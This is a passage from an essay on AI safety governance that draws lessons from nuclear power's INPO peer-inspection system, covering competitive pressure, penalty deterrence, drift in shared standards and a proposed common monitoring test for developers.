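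The high-reliability findings may transfer poorly to AI. Carrier crews understand their equipment and repeat the same operations every day, while AI developers work with models that nobody fully understands and replace them every few months. Perrow's theory still suggests preferring remedies that loosen coupling, such as closed training environments and quick ways to stop a model, because they give people time to intervene in a failure they did not foresee.

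### Pressure that no single company can remove

A developer can give its safety staff more independence, but competitive pressure will return at every release. OpenAI's late-2026 proposal for shared thresholds and talk of an industry standards body are attempts to deal with that pressure.

The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer has used the grades to help set premiums. Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the utilities' belief that one more serious accident could ruin them all.

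The average American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Output also rose from about 56% of the maximum to about 88% in 2000, so safety and production improved together. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. INPO's inspectors and the NRC's both missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

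Stronger commercial incentives did not undo the improvement at nuclear plants. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied plants that regulated utilities had sold to companies selling power at market prices. She found no sign that safety got worse, and some measures may have improved. An unplanned shutdown stops revenue, so owners had a commercial reason to prevent some of the faults that worried inspectors. AI developers would have this reason only for failures that interrupt sales.

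INPO also had a regulator behind it. The NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the company's management to its board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure alone might not have removed them while the plant was still earning money.

Utilities had reasons to cooperate that AI developers may lack. In 1979 most utilities had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one company's accident might send business to another. But a catastrophe could bring harsh regulation for all of them, which gives them some common interest in preventing one.

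A shared rule would also need penalties large enough to deter violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains $500 million by skipping a month of required tests and that inspectors would catch this half the time. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make skipping the tests unprofitable, a thousand times SB 53's maximum for a violation. Even a fine that large would do little to deter managers who sincerely believe the tests are unnecessary, so a standards body would also need inspectors who can look for problems the company has stopped noticing.

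Shared rules can drift too. Barkett and colleagues point out that in a young industry with no mature standard, common practice becomes the baseline. If every developer used the same threshold and they all relaxed it together, there would be no stricter rival to make the change look abnormal. The body that sets the threshold should therefore include people from outside the companies it restrains. Government involvement may be necessary anyway, because antitrust law limits agreements among competitors to hold back products, and an American agreement would not bind developers elsewhere.

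A modest start would be for one outside body to run the same test on every participant's models. OpenAI's proposed first check, on monitoring, would suit this. The companies would need to agree beforehand on what score counts as failing and what a developer must stop doing if its models fail.
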